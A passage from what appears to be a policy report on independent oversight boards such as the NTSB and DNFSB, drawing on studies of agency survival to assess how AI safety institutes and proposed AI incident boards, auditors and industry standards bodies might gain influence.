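PCLOB's leadership score was higher than the Federal Reserve Board's, but its decision score was below average. The NTSB had the highest decision score of the four. In a survey of nearly 2,400 federal executives in 2007 and 2008, those at agencies with high decision scores reported less White House influence over policy. Leadership scores made no detectable difference to reported influence.

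This pattern fits the cases better than the usual emphasis on terms and party limits. But the Chemical Safety Board sent Congress the president's request for $0 even though it was free from White House budget review. *Measuring the formal independence of regulatory agencies* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) similarly found that, across 175 regulators worldwide, the method of choosing their heads was unrelated to their overall formal independence.

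Insulation seems to help an agency survive. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, followed 423 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end, 59 percent had closed or gone through a major reorganization, and the median agency had lasted ten years. Lewis estimated how each design feature changed an agency's lifetime while holding the others constant. A feature with coefficient *b* multiplies the expected lifetime by *e*^*b*.

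| Feature | Coefficient | Lifetime multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|
| Congress created it by statute | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| Fixed terms | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| Party balance | 1.16 | 3.2 |
| Bypasses normal White House budget review | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| A commission or board runs it | −0.69 | 0.5 |

A board structure alone halved an agency's expected life. An agency with a board, fixed terms and party balance lasted about two and a half times as long as a single-headed one without those protections (the coefficients add up to 0.90). The fixed-terms estimate is the least certain. An agency's size, which Lewis judged by whether it had its own line in the budget, made no detectable difference.

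Lewis argues that insulated agencies stay closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close them, but assumes this link without measuring it. The data exclude advisory commissions, and an agency can last for decades without influencing anyone.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an agency's risk of closure peaks about five years after it begins. They attribute this to politicians needing time to learn whether an agency is failing, and to closure being expensive and hard to reverse. The expense also explains why closures were less common when the deficit was high. CAISI will reach its fifth anniversary in November 2028, the month of the next presidential election. An average over hundreds of agencies can't predict what will happen to one, but CAISI also lacks every protection in Lewis's table.

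These findings may not apply to Britain. A US president usually needs Congress to change a statute, whereas a British government with a majority can normally pass a new one. Lewis cites earlier work arguing that formal structures therefore offer weak guarantees in two-party parliamentary systems. Greasley and Hanretty (2016) wrote that researchers had not tested theories of agency closure in such systems, and set out to do so with British agencies from 1985 to 2008. A statute would probably protect the AI Security Institute less than a similar one would protect CAISI.

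### Outside allies

Having allies is the feature most clearly connected with influence. The American Petroleum Institute turned the Chemical Safety Board's advice on trailers into guidance that refineries follow, and Nevada's lawyers gave the Department of Energy a reason to answer the NWTRB. The NTSB's main ally has been Congress. After the Washington collision, the board issued 74 findings and 50 recommendations. By March 2026, House committee leaders had met with the board and revised the ALERT Act, a bill that would require the Transportation and Defense departments and the Federal Aviation Administration to act, according to an NTSB statement (2026).

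Support from sympathetic legislators isn't enough to give a board influence. New Mexico's legislators have taken up the DNFSB's complaints, but they can't order the Department of Energy to do anything. An oversight body can also lose its allies. Carpenter and Lewis recount that Republicans resented the Office of Technology Assessment's move into subjects beyond its original charter, such as health care. The office was safe while Democrats controlled Congress and closed soon after they lost it. The NWTRB has a narrow remit, which gives opponents less to resent.

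### How far eight cases can be trusted

Eight bodies are too few to separate the effects of so many features. The five US boards are not independent tests, because the same president dismissed members at three of them within seven months in 2025. Three of the eight bodies are less than four years old.

The sample also favors boards that lasted. If small advisory bodies with the same features failed quietly in the 1990s, the comparison misses them.

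Influence is easier to see in some fields than others. Plane crashes and the rules that follow them are public. If a DNFSB letter persuades a plant manager to repair a ventilation system, nobody outside may hear of it. Some of the apparent difference in influence between the NTSB and the DNFSB may therefore come from what outsiders can observe.

Cause and effect can also run in either direction. The chemical industry may defend the Chemical Safety Board because its work has been useful, so the board may have gained this ally through its influence. Presidents may be quicker to dismiss members of boards that cause them trouble. As Lewis points out, Congress tends to insulate an agency when it expects to disagree with the president, so the most protected boards may also face the most hostile presidents.

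The counterexamples are stronger evidence than the correlations. One well-documented case, such as the DNFSB's, is enough to show that a duty to respond doesn't guarantee influence, but eight cases are too few to show that such a duty makes no difference.

### What changes when the subject is AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of research comparing AI with nuclear technology, describes the work on domestic safety rules as "quite optimistic" about adapting proven methods. It also lists differences between the two, including AI's opaque models, control by technology companies, unclear safety goals and sensitive information. The boards' records suggest that some of these differences matter much more than others.

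The Chemical Safety Board and the NTSB also review private companies, so private ownership alone isn't the obstacle. Unlike boards that depend on a company's consent, both can legally demand evidence.

**Speed.** The Secretary of Energy's deadlines under the DNFSB's formal procedure add up to 530 days, about a year and a half, from the draft recommendation to the finished work. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 that September. Advice about one model could be out of date before a reply was due, but advice about a developer's testing or safeguards can also apply to later models. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

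Publishing some test results could help attackers, but PCLOB and the DNFSB have long reviewed classified work and published what they could. An AI safety institute could do the same if it had a firm rule on what to release and when. CAISI has no such rule.

With few staff of its own, an AI institute relies on developers' staff much as the NTSB relies on manufacturers' engineers. Unlike the NTSB, it can't punish a company by excluding it, because that would end the test.

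The two accident boards mostly explain harm that has already happened, when there is physical evidence and the public is shocked. AI testers usually warn about harm that may never happen, so they are more like the DNFSB.

### Proposals for new AI bodies

One group of proposals would copy the NTSB. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) would let a government agency collect whatever information it needed to find an incident's root cause. Developers would have to make any changes the agency then recommended to their security or safety measures. The proposal leaves open how the agency should decide when to use that power.

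This plan combines two jobs that American aviation divides between the NTSB and the Federal Aviation Administration. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that companies, regulators and investigators must be separate, because otherwise companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicize them. The paper draws partly on work by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis, who wants the EU to separate AI incident reporting from liability, as aviation does, and to have independent authorities investigate.

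The boards' experience supports separating investigation from regulation and liability. Companies have less reason to resist an investigator whose conclusions can't be used in a damages suit, and a US agency that could order changes would probably lose its members' removal protection. But separation works in aviation because there is a regulator to receive the advice. The United States has no AI regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, so an AI investigation board would have to persuade companies or Congress. In the EU, the AI Office could act as the regulator. *Beyond Training* concludes that no past model is a complete template.

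Other proposals rely on independent auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for auditors with deep, secure access to companies' non-public information, because most outside assessments now rely on public information. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton listed conditions in response. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators, who see a great deal, and many outside auditors, who are more independent but see less.

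Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed the idea in an essay that July. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers and can fine its members, but works under a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Wheeler argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that AI needs public oversight to make companies' decisions serve the public interest. An industry body could start sooner than a new agency and hire more easily, but it would depend on the firms it judged for funding and access.

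Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some independent evaluators too, for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about AI. Few people have the skills to test frontier models, and many of them come from that movement or from the labs. A public board can at least publish its members' interests, bar them from cases where they have a conflict, and limit how many belong to one political party. A private evaluator may adopt similar rules, but a lab that dislikes the result can hire a different evaluator next time.
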